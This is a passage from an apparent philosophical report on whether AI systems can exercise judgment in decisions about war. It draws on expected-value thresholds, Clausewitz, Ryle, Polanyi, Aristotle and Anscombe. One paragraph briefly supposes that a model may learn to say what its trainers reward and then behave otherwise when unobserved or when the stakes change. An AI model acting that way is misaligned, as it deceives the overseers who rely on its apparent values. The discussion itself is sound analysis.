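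Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to create situations where data is poor and judgment is difficult. An enemy facing a machine that is good at one problem has a motive to change the problem, by feeding the machine false data, using tactics missing from its training data, or moving the fight to targets that divide the other side's public. They therefore think wars in which AI is widely used may be longer and less decisive. Iran's attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz may be an example, but a weaker state would have had reason to do the same against any strong opponent, even one that did not use AI.

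### One forecast, two decisions

Suppose a government is considering an attack, and a system puts the chance of success at *p* = 0.7. Let *B* be the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure, both measured from how things stand today, and assume for now that not attacking leaves things as they are. The expected value of attacking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is above zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

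If *B* is 100 and *L* is 150, the threshold is 150/250, or 0.6. The forecast of 0.7 is above it, the expected value is 70 − 45 = 25, and the state attacks. A second cabinet has the same intelligence but regards failure as a catastrophe and puts *L* at 400. Its threshold is 400/500, or 0.8, the expected value is 70 − 120 = −50, and it refrains. Both cabinets believe the forecast and calculate correctly.

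Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters here. At *p* = 0.7, the two sides balance when *L* is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times *B*. The forecast therefore reduces the decision to whether failure would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as success would be good. This helps, and it helps more as the forecast gets closer to 0 or 1. At *p* = 0.05, an attack is worthwhile only if success would be more than 19 times as good as failure would be bad, and few cabinets would think so. A forecast can thus settle a choice in practice when almost any valuation that people actually hold leads to the same answer. When the forecast is in the middle of the range, the choice depends mostly on the valuation.

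The assumption that not attacking leads to no loss is itself a value judgment, and often a bad one. If the enemy will otherwise attack next year, causing a loss of *C*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *C*) / (*B* + *L*). With *B* at 100, *L* at 400 and *C* at 100, it is 0.6 again, and the cautious cabinet should attack. This is the calculation behind preventive war, and it is easy to exaggerate *C*.

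As with Ukraine, the probability also depends on what counts as success. If the chance of driving an enemy army out of a border province is 0.7, the chance of keeping it out for five years may be only 0.5. At 0.5, with *B* and *L* still at 100 and 150, the attack no longer passes the test.

The 0.7 is also hard to check. Friedman observes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that when a general gives a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses, it is hard to know whether the estimate was bad or the general was unlucky. Telling the two apart takes many such forecasts, and wars are rare. An error in the estimate could mislead the cabinet with the threshold of 0.6, which should not attack if the true figure is 0.55.

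### What the sum leaves out

Some considerations aren't weighed as quantities. Suppose the government has promised a neutral neighbour never to attack anyone through its airspace, and the plan needs that airspace. If breaking the promise only added 30 points to the plan's costs, a large enough *B* would always justify breaking it, and someone who treats promises like that has hardly made any. A promise normally rules out an option. Rights work in much the same way, since most people don't think a big enough victory would justify deliberately killing civilians. Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter in the end, would disagree, and many others would allow exceptions in an extreme emergency.

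Treating a rights violation as an infinite loss doesn't work, because almost any military action has some small chance of violating somebody's rights, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss would outweigh everything else. It works better to set limits on the options before calculating which is best. Goldfarb and Lindsay's account allows for this, because they include "negative limits" as well as positive objectives in what a commander must specify. Software can apply such limits by discarding the plans that break them. The objection is therefore a conceptual one against treating the whole decision as a single calculation. It doesn't show that machines are useless once there are limits, but somebody has to set those limits and decide when an emergency is bad enough to override them.

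Miller and colleagues recommend maximising expected value except where losses can put a player out of the game, a problem known as "gambler's ruin". Gains and losses tend to even out over hundreds of air-support missions, but a state that might not survive its first defeat can't rely on the average.

### Machines that argue about goals

In 2023 Lindsay described all the AI then getting so much attention, language models included, as automated prediction. That description fits the systems of 2026 less well. They can suggest and criticise war aims, rank the possible outcomes of an attack, and flag a plan as giving too little weight to refugees. By the economic definition this is judgment, or at least has the form of judgment.

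The sentence "This war is not worth it" is a valuation, even when a language model produces it by predicting the next word. A defender of the view that only people can judge could reply that the system is still only predicting, but this confuses how a machine works with the question its output addresses. If everything a language model writes counts as prediction, that view becomes true by definition and is no guide to what machines can do. Prediction and judgment still concern different questions, what will happen and how much it matters, but the distinction no longer separates what machines do from what people do.

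Value judgments also enter long before the final choice. Whoever sets the alarm threshold in software that detects preparations for an attack has to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, and that threshold is much like *L* / (*B* + *L*). *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that when agents built on language models merge data and analyse intelligence, they make human judgment at that stage "ineffectual and vacuous", even if a person makes the final decision. The paper calls its main claim "rather intuitive". Its argument concerns targeting, but it seems likely to apply to cabinets to some extent, because ministers can weigh only the outcomes included in their briefing.

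People who say that judgment must stay human make claims of different strengths. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but holds that nobody can rely on it for judgment. That is a technical claim that better machines could overturn. Goldfarb and Lindsay go further in The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*. They write that questions about the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of leaders such as Putin and Zelenskyy are not really about prediction, and that "only humans" can answer them. This can't be quite right, because Zelenskyy's staff would want a forecast of how much Putin is willing to sacrifice. That is a question of fact for them, even though Putin has to make a value judgment about how much Russia should sacrifice.

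### Learning what people value

If software can estimate what an enemy leader values, it can presumably do the same for the leader it serves. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, on the ground that an AI then had no way to work out a person's valuations. That assumption was already doubtful. The chapter "Predicting Judgment" in the book *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes how Waymo's driverless cars had to learn to avoid sudden stops for the comfort of passengers. In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues also foresee that people may study human judgments in order to program them. Developers of language models now routinely ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a system to predict the choice.

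The threshold formula shows how this might work for war. Suppose a government has attacked whenever it put its chance of success at 0.7 or higher, and held back whenever it put that chance at 0.6 or lower. Its threshold must lie in between, so it regards failure as between 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as success is good. With more choices to learn from, software could narrow the range and apply the result to the next crisis.

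However, the calculation needs the odds that leaders believed, which may be far from the true ones. If a leader attacked when 90 per cent sure of winning, the choice shows only that the leader thought failure less than nine times as bad as success was good. But the true odds may have been 58 per cent, the rate at which Friedman's officials were right when they said 90. Software that assumes the leader knew the true odds will then infer that the leader thought failure less than 1.4 times as bad as success was good. It will treat overconfidence as indifference to loss, and may recommend wars that the leader would not have wanted at those odds.

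Asking people directly avoids this mistake, and JUDGE is early evidence that it can work. Experienced military personnel put a number on the value of each mission, and the machine maximised the total. It outperformed a simulation of the existing procedure, but the two were compared on expected utility, which is what JUDGE maximises, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. People also exaggerate when something depends on their answers. Miller and colleagues found that units asking for air support almost always gave their requests top priority, which made the ratings meaningless. Ministers who knew that a machine would act on their stated values would also be tempted to exaggerate.

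### Whose values, and for which war

Even a perfect record of what people value does not determine whose values should count. In the first scenario of the JUDGE trial, participants' ratings of the same requests had an average correlation of only 0.41 in one group and 0.24 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement improved in the second scenario, but the participants had military experience and were rating air missions. A whole country is likely to disagree much more about a war.

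Suppose three ministers all put *B* at 100, but put *L* at 150, 200 and 400. Their thresholds are 0.6, 0.67 and 0.8, so with a forecast of 0.7, two of the three would attack. If software averages their valuations instead, *L* is 250 and the threshold is 0.71, which favours refraining. More data about the ministers wouldn't help, because the software already has their exact views. Somebody has to choose between voting and averaging, and decide whether to ask the ministers, the conscripts or the people who would be bombed. This reply is moral, and better machines would not weaken it. It applies equally to a cabinet without machines, but there a constitution normally settles who decides.

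Miller and colleagues thought that "true" values were inaccessible and perhaps undefined, so they tested for coherence instead. For example, a system that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Coherence is a reasonable requirement but a weak one for decisions about war, because a government could be coherent while giving no weight to the lives of its neighbours.

A different reply is that past choices don't cover an unprecedented war. A system trained on decisions about sanctions and air strikes may have little to go on when the question is whether to risk a nuclear exchange to save an ally. This problem is mostly technical. Researchers could record what leaders choose in hundreds of imaginary crises, and the leaders haven't lived through the new war either. But part of the problem is conceptual. Agrawal and colleagues treat judgment as the effort of discovering payoffs, as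 if the payoffs already existed. Someone facing a new situation may have no settled valuation to discover, and may form one only by arguing it through with colleagues. Until then, the software can at most predict what they will conclude.

Even if a machine could predict a leader's decision perfectly, it still seems wrong to say that the leader has decided. An American analyst who correctly predicts an order from Putin has not given the order, and a parliament has not voted just because a polling firm knows how every member would vote. The difference is conceptual. Valuing an outcome means taking a position on it, while predicting that someone will take that position is only making a statement about them.

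People can, however, authorise a prediction to stand in for a choice. A shareholder can give a friend a proxy with the instruction "vote as I would", and is then bound by the friend's guess. A head of government could sign a similar instruction for a machine. As with a law to adopt whatever purpose a machine recommends, any objection has to be moral. One such objection is that the leader may learn of the decision only after the attack has begun, and so lose the chance to see the prediction first and reject it.

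## Theoretical and practical knowledge of war

A leader who insists on seeing a machine's prediction before acting on it presumably thinks she might notice something wrong with it. Many soldiers and philosophers would say that practical knowledge lets her notice. They think people gain this knowledge by doing things, whereas a machine has only the theoretical knowledge found in books. But "practical knowledge" can mean a skill, an ability to grasp a situation quickly, a sound character or an agent's awareness of what she is doing, and a machine could have some of these without the others.

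### A general who halts

Suppose a general has driven an invading army out of a province that her country lost the year before. Her troops have covered 150 kilometres in nine days and the enemy is still retreating. Her staff's software estimates a 65 per cent chance of reaching the enemy's capital within a month, and her government has let her decide whether to cross the border. She stops at the river that marks the border and orders the army to dig in. This is a strategic decision, although a soldier makes it, because it determines whether a war to recover a province becomes a war to overthrow a government.

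Clausewitz explains why such decisions are hard in *Culminating Point of the Attack*, a chapter of *On War*. An attacker usually grows weaker by advancing, and few advances lead straight to peace. Most reach a point where the attacker has just enough strength left to hold what it has taken and wait for a settlement. Anyone who goes further risks a counterblow that is usually much more violent than the original attack. A commander who is succeeding is tempted to go past this point, and so many things affect the balance of strength that she has to find the point by what he calls "the fine tact of judgement". She also cannot halt the advance to think it over, because Clausewitz holds that an advance that has once had to halt does not usually resume.

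### Rules and the ability to apply them

In Book Two of *On War*, Clausewitz attacks writers who had tried to turn war into a calculation. Some made everything depend on superior numbers, others on supply. One writer combined an army's supplies, communications and line of retreat into the idea of a "base", then replaced the base with its length, and finally with the angle between the base and the army. Clausewitz thinks such work has some value as analysis but none as instruction. He believes theory should educate the mind of a future commander, as a sensible tutor does, but should not accompany the commander to the battlefield.

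He contrasts the commander with an architect. To find out how strong a pier must be, an architect can apply a formula that he did not discover and only half understands, and the pier will stand. A commander can't work like this, because the situation keeps changing and she may have to decide at any moment. What she has learned must become so much a part of her that it turns into "real power". The general at the river read about culminating points at staff college. She learned a list of things that wear an attacker down, but she could not have learned from her reading that her own army would reach its limit at this river.

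Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, turned a similar observation into a general argument. He distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, and one of his examples is a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles without being a shrewd general. He argued that people must at some point be able to act intelligently without first consulting a rule. Picking the relevant rule out of thousands is itself something people do well or badly, so it would require another rule, and so on without end. Applying the rule raises the same difficulty, because a person must still judge how a general rule fits a particular situation.

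Applied to machines, the argument would run:

1. A machine has only general rules.
2. No number of rules adds up to the ability to apply them.
3. So a machine cannot have the ability that a general needs.

This is a conceptual argument, and it proves too much. A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition without looking up a further rule for applying them, because its circuits enable it to do so, much as training enables a person. Ryle's regress shows that no one's intelligence can consist entirely of consulting rules, but it doesn't show that only people can end the regress. If a decision tree from the 1970s would have been a bad guide to when an army should halt, that is probably because its rules were too crude, which is a technical fault.

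Another of Ryle's distinctions, between satisfying standards of good performance and applying them to one's own conduct, seems more promising for sceptics. A good clock keeps perfect time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but nobody calls either intelligent, because neither applies such standards to what it does. A sceptic could say the same of planning software and give all the credit for its performance to its developers.

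But Ryle's explanation of applying standards doesn't help the sceptic much. He means being ready to notice and correct one's lapses, to repeat and improve on what worked, and to learn from other people's examples. Software that found its fuel estimates for the past week too optimistic, revised them and recommended an earlier halt would be doing some of this. Ryle also writes that what separates sensible conduct from silly conduct is "not their parentage but their procedure", so it is hard to use his account to dismiss a skill just because engineers produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* criticises recent writers on knowing how for ignoring most of his arguments about mental concepts. Using only his slogan against machines overlooks his main target, the idea that a hidden mental act lies behind every skilful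 one. On his view, whether a machine knows how to command seems to be a technical question about what it can do.

Clausewitz's comparison with the architect may apply better to the person using the software than to the software. A general who reads "65 per cent" off a screen is, like the architect, relying on a result that is not her own. One of Clausewitz's reasons against this has lost some force, since a result that arrives in seconds is nearly as available as one in her head. His other reason still holds, because the enemy, and perhaps the enemy's allies, will react to the general's plans, whereas stone doesn't react to the architect's. She has to know whether the 65 per cent depends on a neighbouring power staying out of the war, and to suspect that this power might enter it. Gallitelli applies Clausewitz's view of theory to AI planning tools and concludes that they should assist commanders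 without deciding for them. This conclusion is reasonable for tools that leave out morale and the enemy's reactions, but it depends on those defects, which developers may be able to fix.

### Skill that nobody can put into words

The general could not explain some of what she knows. Polanyi (1962) begins *Tacit Knowing* with riding a bicycle and swimming. He can do both, but he can't say how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he describes this as the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

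Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, also tried to explain why this happens. According to Polanyi, people who attend to a whole rely on many particulars without attending to them, and are unsure or quite ignorant of what these particulars are. If they turn their full attention to one particular, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. The general listens to her brigade commanders on the radio and senses that the army is nearly spent. She is relying on pauses, a flatness in their voices, and perhaps the number of trucks she saw at the roadside that morning. If her chief of staff asked for her evidence, she might mention the trucks and leave out the rest.

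The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew a related distinction in his essay "Rationalism in Politics", first published in 1947. Technical knowledge is what people can formulate in rules and learn from a book, such as recipes. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people pick it up by working alongside someone who already has it. Oakeshott thought that every activity involves both and that modern politicians wrongly believed technical knowledge was all there was. Polanyi is mostly interested in what a person can say about her own skill, and Oakeshott in how skills pass from one person to another. Oakeshott would care most that the general spent four years as a junior officer on the staff of someone who knew when to stop.

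The technical argument from tacit knowledge to the limits of AI is that no machine can know what an experienced commander knows, because machines can do only what somebody can spell out for them and nobody can spell out that knowledge. The premise about machines was a fair description of most software for several decades.

Systems that learn can acquire skills that nobody has stated as rules. Military Strategy Magazine described in 2023 how an artificial neural network works. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between them carries a number that sets how much the output of one unit affects the next. During training, these numbers change until the network gives suitable outputs, without anyone writing down how to do the task. AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go at the highest level this way, although strong players can't state rules for finding a good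 move. Language models produce idiomatic English, although nobody gave them a complete grammar and no linguist has one. Developers can't derive a full description of the skill from the numbers after training either, so a trained network has know-how that nobody can fully put into words.

A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that no person can describe, provided the skill leaves enough traces in data. The same holds for Oakeshott's apprenticeship, as far as it works by example. A system that had recorded every order, report and conversation at a headquarters for twenty years would have the examples of a long apprenticeship, except for anything the recordings did not capture.

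The 2023 article also describes the more sceptical view of the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who argued that computation can never produce understanding and that machines would therefore remain confined to narrow tasks. The general-purpose models of 2026 contradict his prediction about narrow tasks. His claim about understanding is still disputed, but it has nothing to do with tacit knowledge because, if true, it would apply equally to skills that people could write down in full.

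### Learning without feedback

A better reason to doubt that a machine could learn when to halt an army is the lack of clear feedback. A cyclist who leans too far finds out within a second, and a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the result of each one. A general who halts at a river never finds out what would have happened if she had crossed it. If she had crossed and lost her army, historians would have recorded a mistake, but because she stopped, they can only argue over whether she gave up a victory. Military history therefore offers a machine few clear lessons about when to halt.

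Simulated wars would supply more feedback, but only about the simulated enemy. In one of the article's examples, an amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by building a large loop of stones while drawing its moves to a corner. The gap in the program's skill became visible only when an opponent exploited it. War gives opponents many more ways to exploit such gaps. Gallitelli cites Tolstoy's contrast between war and chess, in which the player sees the whole board and the rules never change. Clausewitz denies that war is an art or a science, because it is directed at something that lives and reacts, and compares it instead to competition in business.

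These are serious technical difficulties, but the general shares most of them. Intuition about a situation deserves trust mainly where results have often corrected it. Her ability to hear when officers are exhausted probably meets that test, because she has commanded tired troops many times and seen what they could still do. Results have corrected her sense of how the enemy's government will respond to a halt far less often. The argument from tacit skill thus seems weakest for strategic decisions, where people most want to use it, because a human expert's intuition has had the least chance to become reliable there.

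### The quick eye and the courage to act on it

Clausewitz uses the French phrase *coup d'oeil*, a glance of the eye, for the talent of seeing what to do without working through all the evidence. The phrase first referred to judging ground and timing in battle, above all with cavalry. Clausewitz extends it to the mind's eye, so that it means quickly discovering a truth that an ordinary mind would either miss or reach only after long study. A general has this talent if she sees in one evening, from a map and a handful of reports, that her army is near its culminating point, and a later inquiry takes six months to establish the same thing.

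Clausewitz defines the talent for such a glance by its result, a truth found quickly, and doesn't require any particular way of finding it. A sceptic might argue that the glance belongs to genius and that machines can only calculate, but a machine that reliably found such truths quickly would meet Clausewitz's definition. Any barrier to building one is therefore technical, and machines are good at speed.

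The quick eye may also matter less to decisions about war than its reputation suggests. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls "readiness of mind" (*ankhinoia*) a kind of skill in guessing. The historian Everett Wheeler proposed that this corresponds to the *coup d'oeil* of eighteenth-century military writers. Rapin (2023) tests that hypothesis in *Shrewdness, coup d'œil, and genius* by comparing treatises from the two periods. Aristotle distinguishes readiness of mind from good deliberation, which takes time, and repeats the advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly. A cabinet considering a war often has days or weeks to deliberate, and Clausewitz says that the *coup d'oeil* belongs more to tactics, though strategy sometimes requires it.

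He pairs the quick eye with resolution, by which he means courage in the face of responsibility. The two don't always go together, since very clever people often cannot decide. The general will need this courage because by tomorrow her president, the newspapers and some of her own officers will ask why she let a beaten enemy escape, and nobody will be able to prove that she was right.

A machine has nothing to lose, so it plausibly can't show the courage that command requires, but this doesn't make its recommendation to halt any worse. Clausewitz describes resolution as a remedy for the torment of doubt, and he objects to using the word for people who have no doubts to overcome. A system that feels no dread of blame doesn't need that remedy. The person who acts on the recommendation does need courage, and she may need more than before if she has to overrule a machine that everyone else in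 the room believes.

### Practical wisdom and good ends

None of the abilities considered so far includes wanting the right thing. An enemy general could have knowledge that he can't put into words, a quick eye and plenty of nerve, and use them to destroy a peaceful country. Aristotle's account differs because it does include wanting the right thing.

Aristotle separates practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from both science and craft. Science, in his sense, concerns what could not be otherwise and can be demonstrated, as in geometry. Craft aims at a product separate from the making of it, such as a house. Practical wisdom is a reasoned capacity to act well with regard to what is good or bad for human beings, and acting well is itself the goal. Someone who does wrong on purpose is not wiser for it, whereas a potter who spoils a pot on purpose may be a better potter than one who spoils it by accident.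 Aristotle's example of a practically wise person is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who he thinks could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

Aristotle calls the ability to hit whatever target one has set "cleverness". It deserves praise if the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, because he thinks vice deceives people about what is worth aiming at. In the case at the river, the general's staff shows cleverness when it works out how far the fuel will go. The general would show practical wisdom by seeing that her country has what it fought for and that taking the capital would bring its people more harm than good.

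Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, give a current military version of the argument. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They accept that AI can inform a commander's deliberation, but they call ethical action "irreducibly human" and deny that a machine can replace the commander's final judgment. Their main worry is that officers who rely on machines will lose their own practical wisdom, which is a separate matter from whether a machine could have any. On that question, an argument in their spirit would have these steps:

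1. Deciding well about war takes practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom takes experience and good ends.
3. A machine has neither.

Aristotle himself is less strict about who can have practical wisdom. He reports that people ascribe it even to some animals that show foresight about their own lives. So it may require having a life of one's own to look after, but not being human.

Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom depends on particulars, which people learn only through years of experience. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light will do less good than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. On subjects that depend on experience, he says, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language". Many people dislike a language model's paragraphs on the horror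 of war for the same reason. But a model trained on the records of hundreds of campaigns has data on more particulars than any general has encountered, though only in written form. Whether written records are enough is a technical question, but generals themselves study history because they think writing can preserve some experience.

It is harder to say whether a machine has ends of its own. A program that is told to reach the capital and searches for the best route has a target, but somebody else set it, and finding the route is only cleverness. A language model may go further and object to a plan that would starve a city, even though nobody mentioned the inhabitants, and it may do so consistently across many different plans. Training produced that tendency, but this can't show that the model lacks ends, because training produces people's ends as well. Ringquist and Thompson quote Aristotle's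 remark that we become just by doing just acts.

Aristotle would want to know why the model objects. He points out that people who do just acts unwillingly, in ignorance or for some ulterior reason are not yet just, because a just person chooses such acts for their own sake. It is often difficult to tell which kind of person one is dealing with, and more difficult with a model, because it may have learned to say what its trainers reward and behave otherwise when the stakes or circumstances change. Evidence that a model kept to its apparent ends under temptation, over a long period and when it had no sign of being watched, would count in its favour. A critic could still insist that the model only behaved as if it cared, but that disagreement would be conceptual, and Aristotle's text doesn't resolve it.

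Aristotle does describe an ability, "understanding" (*sunesis*), that would suit a machine without ends of its own. It concerns the same matters as practical wisdom, but practical wisdom issues commands, whereas understanding only judges, and in particular judges soundly what someone else says about those matters. A system that could tell the general that her reasons for crossing the river were bad would have something very like understanding, even if it wanted nothing itself. So the Aristotelian argument, if it works, still allows that a machine could be an extremely good adviser.

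### Obeying a wise adviser

If the adviser is that good, perhaps an unwise leader should do what it recommends. Aristotle asks why people who lack practical wisdom shouldn't obey those who have it, just as people who want to be healthy follow a doctor's orders instead of studying medicine. Part of his answer is that doing the right thing under orders doesn't make anyone good. To be good, a person has to choose the act for its own sake.

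That answer concerns the leader's character, but other people have more at stake. The conscripts who would have had to cross the river and the families on the far bank care much more about whether the army halts than about whether the general halts out of virtue or because software recommended it. If a machine's advice were reliably wise, this part of Aristotle's account would give us a reason to admire an obedient leader less, but no reason to want her to disobey.

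His claim that bad character makes people misjudge what is worth aiming at is more useful. If it is right, a leader who lacks practical wisdom will have trouble telling a wise adviser from a merely clever one. Patients have less trouble judging doctors because everyone can see whether a doctor's patients recover. Advice about war has no comparable record. A vain president might well choose the system that recommended the march on the capital, and think it the wiser one. This is a practical argument against relying on obedience, and it would apply equally to a human adviser.

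### Leaders who have never fought a war

All of these arguments compare machines with a commander who has the knowledge in question, but critics can fairly object that few leaders have it. If a lack of practical wisdom rules out machines, it seems to rule out most cabinets too. Most heads of government have never fought in a war, let alone directed one, and by Aristotle's standard, which requires good character as well as experience, the number who qualify must be very small. Hardly anyone gets to practise strategy because, according to a Military Strategy Magazine article on whether strategy can be taught, nations entrust very few people with truly strategic responsibility.

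Studying war is not enough to prepare someone for high command. The strategist Colin Gray writes that the soldier who best understands Sun Tzu, Clausewitz and Thucydides is not necessarily the best suited to it, because a strategist must also be able to decide and lead. Experience at a lower level does not always help either. Clausewitz says that many officers who were resolute as juniors became timid after promotion, when they saw how much depended on them and found everything around them new.

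Yet Clausewitz also gives the best reply to the objection. He observes that people who previously did entirely different work have often had great success in high command. He attributes this to the knowledge a supreme commander needs, which is limited in extent, though difficult to use. A commander must understand affairs of state, the interests at stake and the characters of the leading people, but doesn't need to know how to build a gun carriage. Politicians spend their careers learning about such things as interests and character. A prime minister who has never seen combat may have spent thirty years learning when an opponent will compromise and when a threat will backfire, and this may be better preparation for deciding on a war than commanding a tank battalion.

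The reply only partly succeeds. Knowing one's own parliament is different from knowing a foreign dictator, and the officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident despite also having relevant careers behind them. Perhaps human leaders could acquire practical wisdom and a machine could not, but that would be little help to a country whose present leader hasn't acquired any. The arguments from skill and practical wisdom are much weaker when the machine is compared, as it realistically should be, with the people who would otherwise decide.

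### Knowing what one is doing

Even a foolish leader normally has one kind of practical knowledge, which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in her book *Intention* (1957). It is an agent's knowledge of what she is doing and why, and she doesn't get it by watching herself. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists may be identical, but they have different roles. If both say butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective's mistake is in his record, while the shopper's is in what he did, and the shopper should exchange the margarine for butter.

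The operators of an enemy drone filming the army at the river are in the detective's position. They can see that the columns have stopped, but not whether the general is ending her offensive or pausing for fuel before she attacks again. Clausewitz treats these as different acts. He thinks it right to stop if one has given up the goal of destroying the enemy as too risky, but a mistake to stop in the belief that this will make the enemy easier to defeat later. The two halts may look the same from above for days. The general knows at once which one she has ordered, because her intention makes it one or the other. She needs reports to find out whether every brigade has stopped, but if one drives on across the bridge, her order has been carried out wrongly and she was still right about what she was trying to do.

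This leads to a conceptual argument that nothing a machine does counts as deciding on war. Deciding on war is an intentional act, and intentional acts involve practical knowledge. Only a being that intends can have this knowledge, and machines don't intend.

The weak point is the claim that machines don't intend. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Present AI systems can answer that question. An AI agent running a supply operation might explain that it is holding back forty trucks as a reserve in case the bridge is destroyed. That reason may have had no influence on what the agent did, but people invent reasons for their conduct too. One can also test the answer to some extent. If engineers build a second bridge and the agent then releases the trucks, it was probably keeping the reserve for the reason it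 gave. Some philosophers would say that an agent that passes enough of these tests has intentions. Others would reply that it only acts as though it had them, and Anscombe's account alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

The most useful part of her account doesn't depend on the answer. She stresses that a single action has many descriptions and that a person may do it intentionally under one but not another. Suppose the general had simply approved a recommendation on her screen, knowing that she was stopping the army. Suppose also that stopping meant abandoning an allied town on the far bank, which was mentioned in an annex she never opened. She would have halted the army intentionally and abandoned the town, but not intentionally. Perhaps nobody would have abandoned it intentionally, unless the software counts as an agent.

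Automated self-defence is the extreme case. If a system starts a war by mistake, the state's leaders learn of it by observation, as the detective learns what is in the basket. They meant to deploy the system, but none of them intended this war or could say what it is for.

This is the strongest version of the argument from practical knowledge, largely because it doesn't rely on machines being bad at anything. Better training may give machines every skill a commander has, and it may be impossible to find out whether their ends are good, but neither would change the position of a president who signed an order without knowing what it would do. The objection about inexperienced leaders doesn't affect this version either, since a leader needs no special wisdom to know what she is doing and why.

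For the same reason, the argument proves less than people usually want. It establishes a conceptual point, that people have decided on a war only if some of them know that they are starting it and why. A leader who starts a stupid war out of vanity may know exactly what she is doing and so meet this condition. The argument sets no limit on how much of the analysis a machine may do, and it doesn't show that machines could never be agents. The claim that people ought not to fight a war nobody decided on in this sense is a further, moral one, though few would reject it. The general at the river would meet this moral requirement if she could explain why she stopped there and what news would make her cross, even if she had first heard all her reasons from the software.

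## Strategic reasoning: what current models can and cannot do

Some critics argue that strategy requires a form of reasoning that no amount of training can give a machine, even though it may be able to learn many of a good commander's other skills. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that this form is abduction, the search for a new explanation that would make sense of puzzling evidence. In their view, machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, and neither form of reasoning can replace the other. They therefore expect AI to remain of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, however much data and computing power it gets.

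### Guessing at the other side of the hill

Suppose an officer sees enemy supply trucks driving to the rear at night. If a retreat followed nine of the last ten times this happened, she can infer by induction that one is likely now. But these trucks have their headlights on. A retreating army normally hides its movements, so she suspects that the enemy wants her to see the trucks and follow them into an ambush. This inference is abduction, and it doesn't depend on any past case of trucks with their lights on. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, quote the Duke of Wellington's description of the business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill".

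The argument against machines runs roughly as follows:

1. Command in war requires abduction.
2. Machine learning can perform only induction.
3. Induction cannot do the work of abduction, however much data there is.
4. So machine learning cannot produce a commander.

The first premise is plausible for strategy, because enemies try to deceive each other and a crisis serious enough to reach a cabinet is rarely much like the last one.

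The second premise seems to rest on a confusion between how a system learns and what it can do afterwards. A language model does learn by induction, since training adjusts it to predict text. But the text includes medical case reports, detective stories and histories of military deception, and a system can hardly become good at predicting those without learning something about how people reason from odd clues to explanations. Only tests can show whether a particular model has learned this.

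Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics. AI systems have produced proofs of statements that mathematicians had tried for years to prove, and computers have checked many of these proofs line by line. The systems can't have copied the proofs from past cases, because nobody had found them before. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one often means guessing an intermediate result that, if true, would imply the conclusion. That guess has much the same form as the officer's guess about the ambush.

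The comparison is limited, though, again because war lacks feedback. A system can try again when a check shows that its guess led to a faulty proof, but the officer gets no such check until she has acted. The proofs therefore show that machines can come up with new hypotheses, which is enough to make the second premise false as it stands, but not that machines can pick the right hypothesis when nothing will correct them in time.

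Hunter and Bowen also call undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can give the right answer in every case, and they cite a proof that even a card game, Magic: The Gathering, can contain such a problem. But people have no such procedure either. A commander needs a good guess about a particular enemy at a particular time, and undecidability doesn't prevent people or AI from making one.

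Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a test closer to war. In *Will machines make strategy?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, he describes asking an early language model how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion, and nine times out of ten it answered "likely", which means 60 to 79 per cent on the scale British intelligence uses. The result is suggestive but weak evidence, because Payne knew the outcome when he chose the question, and a sceptic could say the model only extrapolated from Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

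### The staff exercises at the US Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf think they have seen AI fail at abductive reasoning in practice. In July 2025, army strategists in training had to propose American policy for a scenario in which China had launched a cyber attack. They could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but they never mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan never prompted them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could not raise a consideration missing from the scenario, because it could reason only by induction.

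That explanation is hard to accept. Writers on strategy have often linked Chinese attacks on the United States to Taiwan, so a system that only repeated patterns from its training data should have mentioned it. The students, who presumably can reason by abduction, missed it too. The facilitator said students had tended to leave Taiwan out since it dropped out of the news. The exercise shows only that one model, since superseded, gave poor help on one occasion.

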